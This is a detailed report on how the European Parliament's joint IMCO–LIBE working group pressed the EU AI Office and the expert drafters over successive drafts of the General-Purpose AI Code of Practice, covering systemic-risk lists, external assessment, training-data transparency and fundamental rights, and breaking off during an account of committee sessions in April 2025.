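# The European Parliament working group's sessions with the AI Office on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

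## The Code, the AI Office and Parliament's working group

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide for companies on complying with part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in 2024 and 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, oversaw their work.

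The European Parliament's committees on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) set up a joint working group to follow how the Commission put the AI Act into practice. During the drafting of the Code, the group's members questioned the AI Office and the experts, mostly in closed sessions. The members' main worry was that successive drafts weakened obligations already in the Act.

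### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and to give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

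The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

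Article 55 sets out those duties in a few lines and does not settle which risks a company has to examine, who should do the testing or how much testing is enough. The Code was to supply that detail, so a change of wording in a draft could alter what the Act would require in practice, even though the Act stayed the same.

### What signing the Code proves

Signing the Code does not by itself show that a company complies with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard brings a presumption of conformity. Following the Code does not, and the AI Office can still judge each case on its facts. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes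 a signature as signalling an intent to adhere. After signing, what matters is whether the company follows the Code.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), signatories can expect less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Companies that do not sign keep all their duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Meta is in that position because it refused to sign, as Marcelin and Apraxine noted in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

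The Code also needed an official assessment before signatories could rely on it. Under the wording of Article 56 then in force, the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, had to decide whether the Code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They published a favourable assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The Commission could also approve the Code by an implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, a committee of experts from the member states could block that step by qualified majority. The law has since changed. In the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the paragraph on approval by implementing act no longer appears.

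### Who wrote it

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice but does not specify who should draft them. The AI Office selected outside experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four drafting groups and had them write the code, an arrangement with little precedent in EU regulation. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the process online on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other businesses, rightsholders, academics and civil society organisations. One drafting group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally.

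According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, in each round the drafters presented a text, participants commented in meetings or sent written comments within two weeks, and the drafters revised the text. Providers had separate workshops with the drafters in each round, the first on 23 October 2024, because the Code was addressed mainly to them. Article 56 similarly distinguishes between providers, who may "participate" in drawing up a code, and civil society, academia and others, who "may support the process".

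The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The first draft had 36 pages and the second had 66. The third draft came as four documents, and the final Code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.

It was hard to tell who was responsible for any given sentence in the drafts. The drafts appeared in the experts' names, and the experts could adopt rules that many participants disliked. But the AI Office had appointed the experts, managed the timetable, gave them legal advice and would later help assess the finished Code. A member of Parliament who objected to a passage therefore had reason to raise it with both the experts and the AI Office.

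### Parliament's working group

Parliament planned the working group before drafting of the Code began. By July 2024 IMCO and LIBE had agreed to monitor the AI Act together. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, citing unnamed sources, attributed this to doubts about how openly the AI Office was recruiting staff and about the role of civil society in carrying out the Act. The same month, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), members wrote to the AI Office to object to its plan to involve only providers at first. Parliament modelled the group on its existing groups for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on online platforms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group* quotes MLex, a regulatory news service, as saying that the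 purpose of those groups was to "maintain pressure on the European Commission".

Bertuzzi (2024) reported in MLex that LIBE's coordinators, who speak for the political groups in the committee, approved the new working group on 14 October 2024. Two days later, Kroet (2024) reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that the two would co-chair it. Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat (S&D), represents IMCO and had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, represents LIBE and had entered Parliament only that July. The working group meets monthly and also includes members from the committees on legal affairs, industry and culture, according to *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives.

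Article 56 gives Parliament no role in a code of practice, so the working group could neither amend a draft nor veto the final text. Parliament would have had more power if the Code were a delegated act, the instrument by which the Commission can update the Act's technical annexes, because Parliament may object to a delegated act before it takes effect. The working group could only try to persuade. Its co-chairs could invite officials, drafters and outside speakers and question them, report back to their committees, which meet in public, and issue press statements. Members could also write letters, as Benifei and others did to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in March 2025 (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025).

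The Commission and the drafters consulted the working group in every round of drafting, although Article 56 did not require them to. According to Keuten, McNamara told national parliamentarians in April 2026, without giving dates or names, that the group had met members of the AI Office and the drafters of the Code.

### How a session runs

The European Parliament's page about the group gives the fullest official description of a session, a later one held on 4 February 2026. In the first of its two panels, experts drafting a different code, on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act, presented their progress and exchanged views with members. In the second, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, gave an overview of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a Commission proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act, and discussed it with members. A report to committee followed on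 25 February. The proposal became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The summary identifies the speakers and subjects but includes no questions from members or answers from Sioli. Guests sometimes publish their speeches, which fills part of the gap. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) gives the text of the European Data Protection Supervisor's speech to the group on 4 March 2026. No comparable text by an AI Office official has been found for the sessions on the Code.

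### The calendar and the record

Such groups meet mostly in private, with some public discussion during ordinary committee meetings, as Kroet explained before this one began (*European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*, 2024). No single source gives the working group's full calendar. The European Parliament's *Working Group* page gives the dates for 2024, and Parliament's later page lists most of the reports to committee. At least two reports are missing from that list. One appears in Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, and the other in the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 5 May 2025* (2025).

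Three press items help establish what was on the agenda. MLex's *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress* concerns the first meeting. Stieffatre's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* covers January 2025, and Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* covers February 2025. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* covers the co-chairs' reaction to the final text.

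| Date | Event | Did it concern the Code? | Who spoke for the Commission? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Oct 2024 | First meeting, Strasbourg | AI Act in general | Commission due to brief members; no official named | European Parliament; MLex |
| 21 Nov 2024 | McNamara reports to LIBE | Subject: the first meeting | – | European Parliament |
| 4 Dec 2024 | Second meeting, Brussels | Probably | No one documented | European Parliament |
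| 11 Dec 2024 | Additional meeting | Yes | AI Office invited, with the drafters; no official named | European Commission; European Parliament |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Benifei reports to IMCO | Yes, first draft | – | Stieffatre |
| 27 Jan 2025 | Benifei reports to IMCO | No, Commission guidelines on the Act | – | Stieffatre |
| 6 and 19 Feb 2025 | Meetings planned | No, prohibited AI practices | No one documented | Stieffatre |
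| 17 or 18 Feb 2025 | Benifei reports to IMCO | Yes, second draft | – | Agence Europe; European Parliament |
| 17 Mar 2025 | Report to committee | Subject not listed | – | European Parliament |
| 23 Apr 2025 | Update to LIBE on six meetings | In part | – | Advertising Information Group |
| 28 Apr 2025 | Benifei reports to IMCO | Yes, third draft | – | Advertising Information Group |
| 30 Apr 2025 | Meeting | Subject not listed | No one documented | European Parliament |
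| 19 May 2025 | Report to committee | Subject not listed | – | European Parliament |
| 17 Jun 2025 | Meeting | Subject not listed | No one documented | European Parliament |
| After 17 Jun 2025 | Report on the meetings of 30 April and 17 June | Subject not listed | – | European Parliament |
| 16 Jul 2025 | Co-chairs' press statement | Yes, final text | – | European Parliament; CADE |

The session of 11 December 2024 is the best documented of those on the Code. Parliament's page announced a meeting for that day, and the Commission's timeline lists Parliament's invitation to the AI Office, chairs and vice-chairs under the same date. Neither source confirms who attended. On 12 December, Benifei reported to IMCO on the first draft, and the second draft came out a week later.

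At least one meeting is missing from the table. LIBE heard in April 2025 that the group had met six times, but only five earlier dates are known, and that count assumes both February meetings took place as planned. Benifei reported on the second draft in mid-February, but no meeting with a known date between the draft's publication and that report was announced as being about the Code. The missing meeting may therefore have been about the second draft, in January or early February.

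Parliament's page offers a document on the first meeting and recordings of later reports to committee, but no minutes, and none have appeared elsewhere. Most of what outsiders can learn about the working group's sessions comes from a co-chair's summary, often condensed by a journalist or trade newsletter, and the co-chairs were parties to the dispute. The European Commission's replies are known only where someone repeated them. The provider workshops were better documented, at least for those taking part in the drafting, because the Commission had promised in its call for participants to share the workshop minutes with all of them.

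No known record names Sioli as present at any session on the Code in 2025. She directed the AI Office and may well have attended, but the evidence shows only that the Office took part. The drafters cannot easily clarify this, because each signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

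## The first two drafts: what the working group asked for

### Access to the drafting

Members of Parliament first pressed the AI Office on who would take part. In July 2024, three months before the working group first met, Benifei and other members wrote to the Office about its plan to begin with model providers alone. ANSA reported that they feared this would let the companies "define concrete practices on their own terms". They wanted civil society, academics and a wider range of businesses included from the start.

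On 30 July the AI Office invited all of these groups to apply, as the members had asked, but nobody on record has attributed the decision to their letter. Providers still had their own workshops.

The working group made further requests on 24 October, when it first met the AI Office. *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that members asked for the list of participants and for a chance to give the drafters their views once the first draft was out. The list would have shown them how many of the nearly 1,000 participants represented companies. Benifei told Bertuzzi that Parliament would keep pressing the Commission not to lower its ambitions, and that missteps at this stage could be "disastrous". It is unclear whether the AI Office ever handed over the list.

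The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) confirms that the members got their meeting with the drafters on 11 December, when the chairs and vice-chairs presented their work. The deadline for participants' written comments on the first draft had passed on 28 November, and the second draft was published eight days after the meeting. The drafters also had 354 written submissions to work through. They could still take members' views into account but had little time to act on them.

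### December 2024: objections to the first draft

On 12 December Benifei told IMCO that parts of the first draft needed to be "clarified and strengthened". His remarks are known only from Stieffatre's short news report. The working group wanted providers to be required to share information that would allow models to be checked for bias and compliance with EU data-protection law. It also wanted a clearer method for dealing with systemic risks, and a requirement that providers have an independent expert assess these risks.

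The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) turned the documentation duty in Article 53 into a table of items. A provider would describe its methods for detecting bias in the training data and report the results of any tests it had run. It would not have to test the finished model for bias, so an official might not learn how biased the model was. The provider would also explain whether and how it filtered out private data, but this would not show whether it had a legal basis for using the personal data that remained.

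The request for a clearer method concerned a gap that the drafters had acknowledged. The Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), contains no procedure for deciding whether a particular risk qualifies. The drafters listed six risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

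They did not explain how they had chosen these six, and they asked readers to suggest criteria.

The drafters supplied criteria a week after Benifei's report, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, or practical matters, such as whether a provider could assess the risk. The drafters called this their main change to that part of the Code and did not mention Parliament when explaining it. The AI Office noted that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead, because the definition also binds companies that do not sign the Code.

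Benifei's next report to IMCO, on 27 January 2025, was about guidelines. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025) mentions only that the working group had discussed guidelines on general-purpose AI.

### February 2025: objections to the second draft

Benifei reported on the second draft on 17 February, the week the Commission had originally expected to publish the third. According to a brief summary by the Advertising Information Group, he acknowledged that the list of systemic risks was now more structured but had several objections to the draft.

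Benifei objected that the draft contained no mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights or the environment. Signatories would "commit to treating" five listed risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination and large-scale manipulation. They would only "commit to considering" the risks on a second list, which included privacy infringements, surveillance and harm to the environment. A provider could therefore consider mass surveillance, conclude that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind, and take no further action.

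The objection has firm support in the Act on rights, because the definition of systemic risk names them and Article 55 requires providers to assess such risks. The case is weaker on the environment, which the definition does not name. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's general aims, but to count environmental damage as a systemic risk, a provider would have to treat it as harm to public health or to society as a whole. The second draft was also firmer than the first, under which providers "may identify" risks beyond the main list. The third draft then made assessing most rights risks optional.

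**Serious incidents.** Benifei also said that the definition of a serious incident did not fully match the Act. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents, which providers must report under Article 55, as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- (a) a death or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
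- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The second draft adopted this definition, at least until the AI Office issued other guidance. But it had signatories concentrate on incidents that were "more feasible to identify" and gave points (a), (b) and (d) as examples, leaving out (c). Although the definition matched the Act, the narrower focus could matter as much in practice as a narrower definition, since a company is unlikely to report incidents it has not looked for.

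The drafters had a practical reason for the distinction. Article 3(49) was written for AI systems, meaning finished products, and in the first draft they had asked whether it suited models. The company that made a model may never hear that an employer's recruitment tool built on it rejects older applicants, whereas a death or a power cut is easier to notice.

The final Code covers the missing category, violations of fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, signatories have 15 days to report such violations after learning of their model's involvement. They have the same deadline for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI does not attribute the change to the working group.

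**Training data.** Agence Europe reported that Benifei had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and access to that information for downstream suppliers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. Article 53 entitles these firms to information that enables them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The two drafts support his concern. The second required more detail overall, but it reserved for the authorities some information that downstream firms would have received under the first.

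| Information about training data | Recipients under the first draft | Recipients under the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider obtained the data | Authorities and downstream firms | Authorities and downstream firms |
| Share of the data from each source | Authorities and downstream firms | Authorities only |
| How the provider dealt with private or personal data | Authorities and downstream firms | Authorities only |
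| How the provider dealt with bias in the data | Authorities only | Authorities only |

In both versions, the drafters merely encouraged signatories to consider publishing any of this information.

A coalition of writers, publishers and other rightsholders was also unhappy with the second draft. In a letter (one of the European Magazine Media Association's *Joint letters*), the coalition told Virkkunen that on transparency and copyright the draft "moves further away from meeting the objectives of the Act".

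Benifei's remaining question was whether the draft matched what the European Data Protection Board requires of companies that must prove they processed personal data lawfully. The Board brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Under the second draft, a provider would describe any methods it had used to address personal data in its training material, "where relevant and applicable", but would not have to show that it had been entitled to use the data.

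This objection rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires proof of lawful processing whether or not a company signs the Code. Article 53 of the AI Act does not require this proof, and the drafters could have left the matter to the GDPR. In the working group's view, including the requirement in the Code would have given the authorities the evidence in the same set of documents.

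### Independent assessment, from the first draft to the final text

The request for an independent expert went beyond the wording of the Act. Article 55 leaves open who should test a model, and Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows either internal or external testing. The working group wanted the Code to specify external testing.

The first draft already partly provided for this. Signatories would enable independent expert assessment of risks and mitigations "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers", and would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. The drafters left open when such an assessment would be appropriate and who would qualify to carry it out.

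The second draft answered both questions by specifying who could serve as an external assessor and when a provider would need one. Assessors would need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill, adequate information security and sufficient independence from the provider. Signatories would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" before release, but only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. Even then, a provider could rely on its own staff if it had made a "good faith effort" to find an assessor and failed. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report on the model.

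This was a narrow version of the obligation the working group had asked for. A company with an experienced safety team and a model similar to its competitors' might never need an outside assessor. The drafters said they were trying to reconcile opposing demands. Providers had argued that qualified assessors were still scarce, that outside assessment could be needlessly burdensome, and that it might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters credited the revision to "multiple stakeholder groups" and did not name Parliament.

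The third draft reversed the default, making outside assessment the rule. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments" before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves, but found the draft's safeguards overall "considerably diluted" since the first version. The think tank interface wanted to go further and exempt a provider only if a four-week search had found no qualified assessor.

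The final Code still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. According to ALLAI, a provider can skip it if its model is "similarly safe" to others already on the market, or if no suitable evaluator is available. ALLAI objects to the exception for similar models because two models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how. The argument for the exception is that it spares companies from paying to repeat tests when a new model barely differs from one already in safe use. The exception's effect depends on how strictly the AI Office checks claims of similarity.

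The outside expert's role is also narrower than the working group's request for an independent assessment of "systemic risks and their mitigation". In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes testing the model one of five parts of risk analysis, along with gathering background information, modelling the risk, estimating it and monitoring the model after release. The requirement for outside experts applies to the testing. The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. Between full assessments, it may also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that do not have to follow the Code's detailed rules on evaluation.

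The working group therefore got part of what it asked for. Signatories now commit to outside testing before release, but the commitment has two exceptions and does not include a full independent review of risks and safeguards. None of the available accounts credits the group with this result, and others involved in the drafting had also pressed for mandatory outside testing.

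## The third draft: risks to fundamental rights become optional

In February 2025 Benifei objected that the second draft contained no mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights. In March the drafters instead took discrimination and election interference off the mandatory list. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) opened the last round of drafting on 11 March, with written comments due by 30 March and a final text expected in May.

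### Discrimination, disinformation and elections in three drafts

The first draft, as published by the European Commission, listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic, including discrimination and manipulation. It gave election interference as an example of manipulation, a category that also covered large-scale disinformation.

The second draft, which the European Commission published in December, kept both categories but narrowed them. Discrimination no longer included intentional misuse of a model. A provider would have to consider the risk that a lending tool built on its model accidentally disadvantages an ethnic minority, but not the risk that a lender does this deliberately. The draft also dropped the word "disinformation" but kept election interference and coordinated manipulation campaigns.

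The third draft requires providers to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moves discrimination and threats to democratic processes to Appendix 1.2, a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory, except for intentional misuse | Appendix 1.2 |
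| Disinformation | Mandatory | Not named, but partly covered by manipulation | Appendix 1.2, as "false content" |
| Election interference | Mandatory | Mandatory | Not named; Appendix 1.2 has "democratic processes" |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question to readers | Providers must consider it | Appendix 1.2 |

Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, but the third draft redefined it. The focus moved from damage to public debate and democratic values, as in the second draft, to the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons", particularly over several exchanges with a model, that leads people into decisions causing significant harm on a large scale. A chatbot that talked large numbers of people out of voting might still have qualified, but a flood of invented news stories probably would not.

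A provider still had to assess a risk listed in Appendix 1.2 if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk at a systemic level and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a provider found that its new model ranked job applicants with foreign names lower than others. If older and weaker models did the same, the provider could conclude that the bias was not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out of its assessment. The provider would have to record the risks it had selected in its report to the AI Office, so officials could at least see the omission.

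The drafters used weaker language in their notes than in the rule, describing the risks in Appendix 1.2 as ones "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

If a provider did not select a risk, most of the draft's later requirements did not apply to that risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, described the consequences. A provider had to define levels of severity for each risk it selected and decide which level would be unacceptable. There would be no such limit for discrimination unless the provider selected it. Outside assessment, which the third draft made the rule, would not fill this gap, because assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had selected.

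### The letter of 25 March

Two weeks after the draft came out, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) contains the full letter. Five were sitting members of Parliament: Benifei, Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn of Renew, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov had left Parliament. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister, had led the talks for the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

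Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* refers to seven MEPs, which is correct only if the two former members are included. McNamara, who entered Parliament after the negotiations, did not sign. The letter came from the Act's negotiators, not the working group, but it showed that Benifei's complaint had support in four political groups.

The signatories wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and that the negotiators had never intended this. "Entirely" was too strong, because two conditions were attached to Appendix 1.2, but it was close to the drafters' own description.

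Their legal case began with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Recital 110 gives examples, including harm to democratic processes, discriminatory bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The drafters had moved most of these risks to Appendix 1.2.

The signatories then accused the drafters of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks the provider of a covered model must assess. Under Article 51, the rules cover models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on criteria that include its reach. The signatories argued that the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk the model may pose. They compared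 this with the Digital Services Act, under which a designated platform cannot set aside a risk by arguing that it is not significant enough.

The distinction matters most for a model that is widely used but not especially advanced. The Commission might designate it because millions of people rely on it, and the provider could then leave bias out of its risk assessment because weaker models are biased too. The reason for the designation would not affect which risks the provider had to assess.

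The last part of the argument relied on case C-355/10, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature must lay down the essential rules on a subject in the basic law and may not delegate them. If the scope of systemic risk is an essential rule, neither the AI Office nor outside experts could narrow it through a code.

This was the weakest part of the letter, because the Code is voluntary and was not presented as changing the Act. The Code's draft preamble stated that a gap in the Code does not absolve providers of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that ignored discrimination could therefore follow the Code and still breach Article 55. The case law would have been more persuasive if the Commission had given the Code general validity through an implementing act, as it could at the time. The letter's signatories seem to have had such a step in mind, since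 they asked Virkkunen to reject, "if necessary", any Code that did not reflect the Act's principles.

### The drafters' reasons for two lists

The drafters also had a textual argument, which the letter did not address directly. Article 3(65) begins by defining systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...", and the drafters said they had "sharpened" the mandatory list to focus on risks that met this condition. The signatories quoted the later part of the definition, on fundamental rights, but left out this opening. Separating the choice of models from the choice of risks does not fully answer the drafters, because the condition is part of the definition of the risk and would apply even if Article 51 did not exist.

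Discrimination may still meet the condition. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against it, which suggests that some bias grows with capability. Recital 110 also lists harmful bias among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A recital cannot override an article, but it helps show what the legislators meant. The definition gives providers grounds to ask whether a particular kind of discrimination is linked to advanced capabilities, but much less support for a list that leaves discrimination out from the start.

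The drafters also considered the risks they had removed to be serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, and named four sets of rules. CDT found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules on AI systems** apply to finished products, and many products built on a GPAI model fall outside the high-risk category. Even the maker of a high-risk product has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model.
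- **The General Data Protection Regulation** covers privacy, but data-protection authorities were still working out case by case how it applies to AI models.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess effects on fundamental rights.

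The drafters had a reasonable point that a product's maker can be best placed to act, since it often knows more about the product's use than the company that trained the model. But Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law also covers, and a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it.

The third draft's remaining explanation was that a flexible list would keep the Code up to date and avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks". That is a reason to let providers add risks, which the second draft already did, but it does not explain why the drafters shortened the mandatory list.

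### What the Commission and the drafters answered

The AI Office had presented the third draft to the member states the day before the letter. According to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes of 24 March, Board members welcomed "the progress and recent changes" in the text. Several wanted governments to have more say and more time to comment, and the Office arranged a briefing on the draft for 3 April. The minutes mention no concern about fundamental rights, but they cover the discussion in a few lines without identifying speakers, so someone may have raised the subject. The "recent changes" may also have referred to the simpler structure. Even so, the welcome is in tension with the letter, whose signatories called themselves representatives of both co-legislators, Parliament and the Council.

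At the same meeting, the Board considered a request from the IMCO and LIBE secretariats to become observers, but decided only to analyse it further. Parliament therefore still had no seat in the body that would help assess the finished Code.

Benifei told Meyer that he and other former negotiators had met AI Office experts on 25 March, the day of the letter. Meyer described them as the people drafting the Code, which could mean the Office's staff, the independent drafters or both. The article does not connect the meeting with the working group. Benifei came away believing that "the issues we raised have been considered" and that there was "space for improvement". Only his account of the meeting is public. His optimism proved justified, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists fundamental rights among the types of risk that providers must work from under the final Code.

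The public replies avoided the legal argument and did not defend the two lists. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would respond to the letter in due course, and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament who chaired the drafting group on governance, welcomed the letter's suggestions on wording and promised to engage with everyone involved.

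Benifei suspected that politics had played a part. US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris in February, and Benifei told Meyer that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions on the Code to satisfy the Trump administration. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) cites an interview in which he also criticised the draft's provisions on copyright and on sharing technical and security information, and again raised the fear that Europe was giving in to Washington. In his published remarks, he does not identify any American request that the drafters met.

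Pressure also came from within the EU. As Marcelin and Apraxine noted, the Commission had made competitiveness and simpler rules a priority after the Act's adoption, so the drafters were adding detail to a law while the Commission was trying to cut red tape.

### Complaints from both sides

Civil society groups took up the negotiators' argument. *Civil society's urgent warning*, an undated joint letter to Virkkunen from 16 organisations and individuals, cited the letter of 25 March as confirmation that the drafters had misread the Act. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights.

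They objected mainly that providers would pick which risks to examine instead of investigating what their models might do to people's rights. The burden would then pass to the firms that build products on the models. Those firms might also receive less help, since a provider could argue that it need not share information about a risk it had not selected.

The signatories singled out child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, calling the third draft's treatment of both a downgrade. It was a downgrade from the second draft, which committed providers to considering such material, but neither earlier draft had put it on the mandatory list.

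On an explanatory page of their website, the drafters had written of making compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied in their letter that all but one of the frameworks cited there failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Following the frameworks would make the Code easier to sign, but companies had written them for their own purposes, not to meet Article 55. The signatories feared that the drafters were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

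The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had members in three of the four drafting groups and complained to the AI Office that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting on 2 April. It cited "the tech industry's overwhelming influence" and a lack of safeguards for the right to information, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information, as De La Feld reported. The draft did mention false content and freedom of expression, but only in Appendix 1.2. By leaving, the organisation drew attention to the problem and gave up its place in the last round, for which the drafters were planning extra workshops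 with civil society.

Companies thought the drafters had not cut enough. The technology industry voiced "serious concerns" within a day of publication, as Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (2025). At the start of April, digital-industry associations from across Europe published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counts 12 associations, while the Czech Confederation of Industry's copy of the letter lists 15, perhaps because some joined later.

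The associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". They wanted lighter reporting obligations, in keeping with the Commission's plans for simpler rules, and clarity for companies that modify someone else's model. They warned that "regulatory overreach" would slow investment and leave Europe further behind. They did not mention discrimination, elections or the two lists of risks in their letter. The letter shows that industry was pressing for a lighter Code, but not that these associations had asked for this particular change.

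### The committee sessions of 23 and 28 April

The working group's concerns reached both parent committees in late April. The Advertising Information Group published the only known account covering both sessions, with a few sentences on each.

LIBE received its update on 23 April. The working group had met six times by then and had dealt with the Code, the AI practices that the Act prohibits, and comments from outside groups on legal clarity. It planned to turn next to simplification of the rules and to contacts with national parliaments. The newsletter's account does not name the speaker or mention any discussion of Appendix 1.2.

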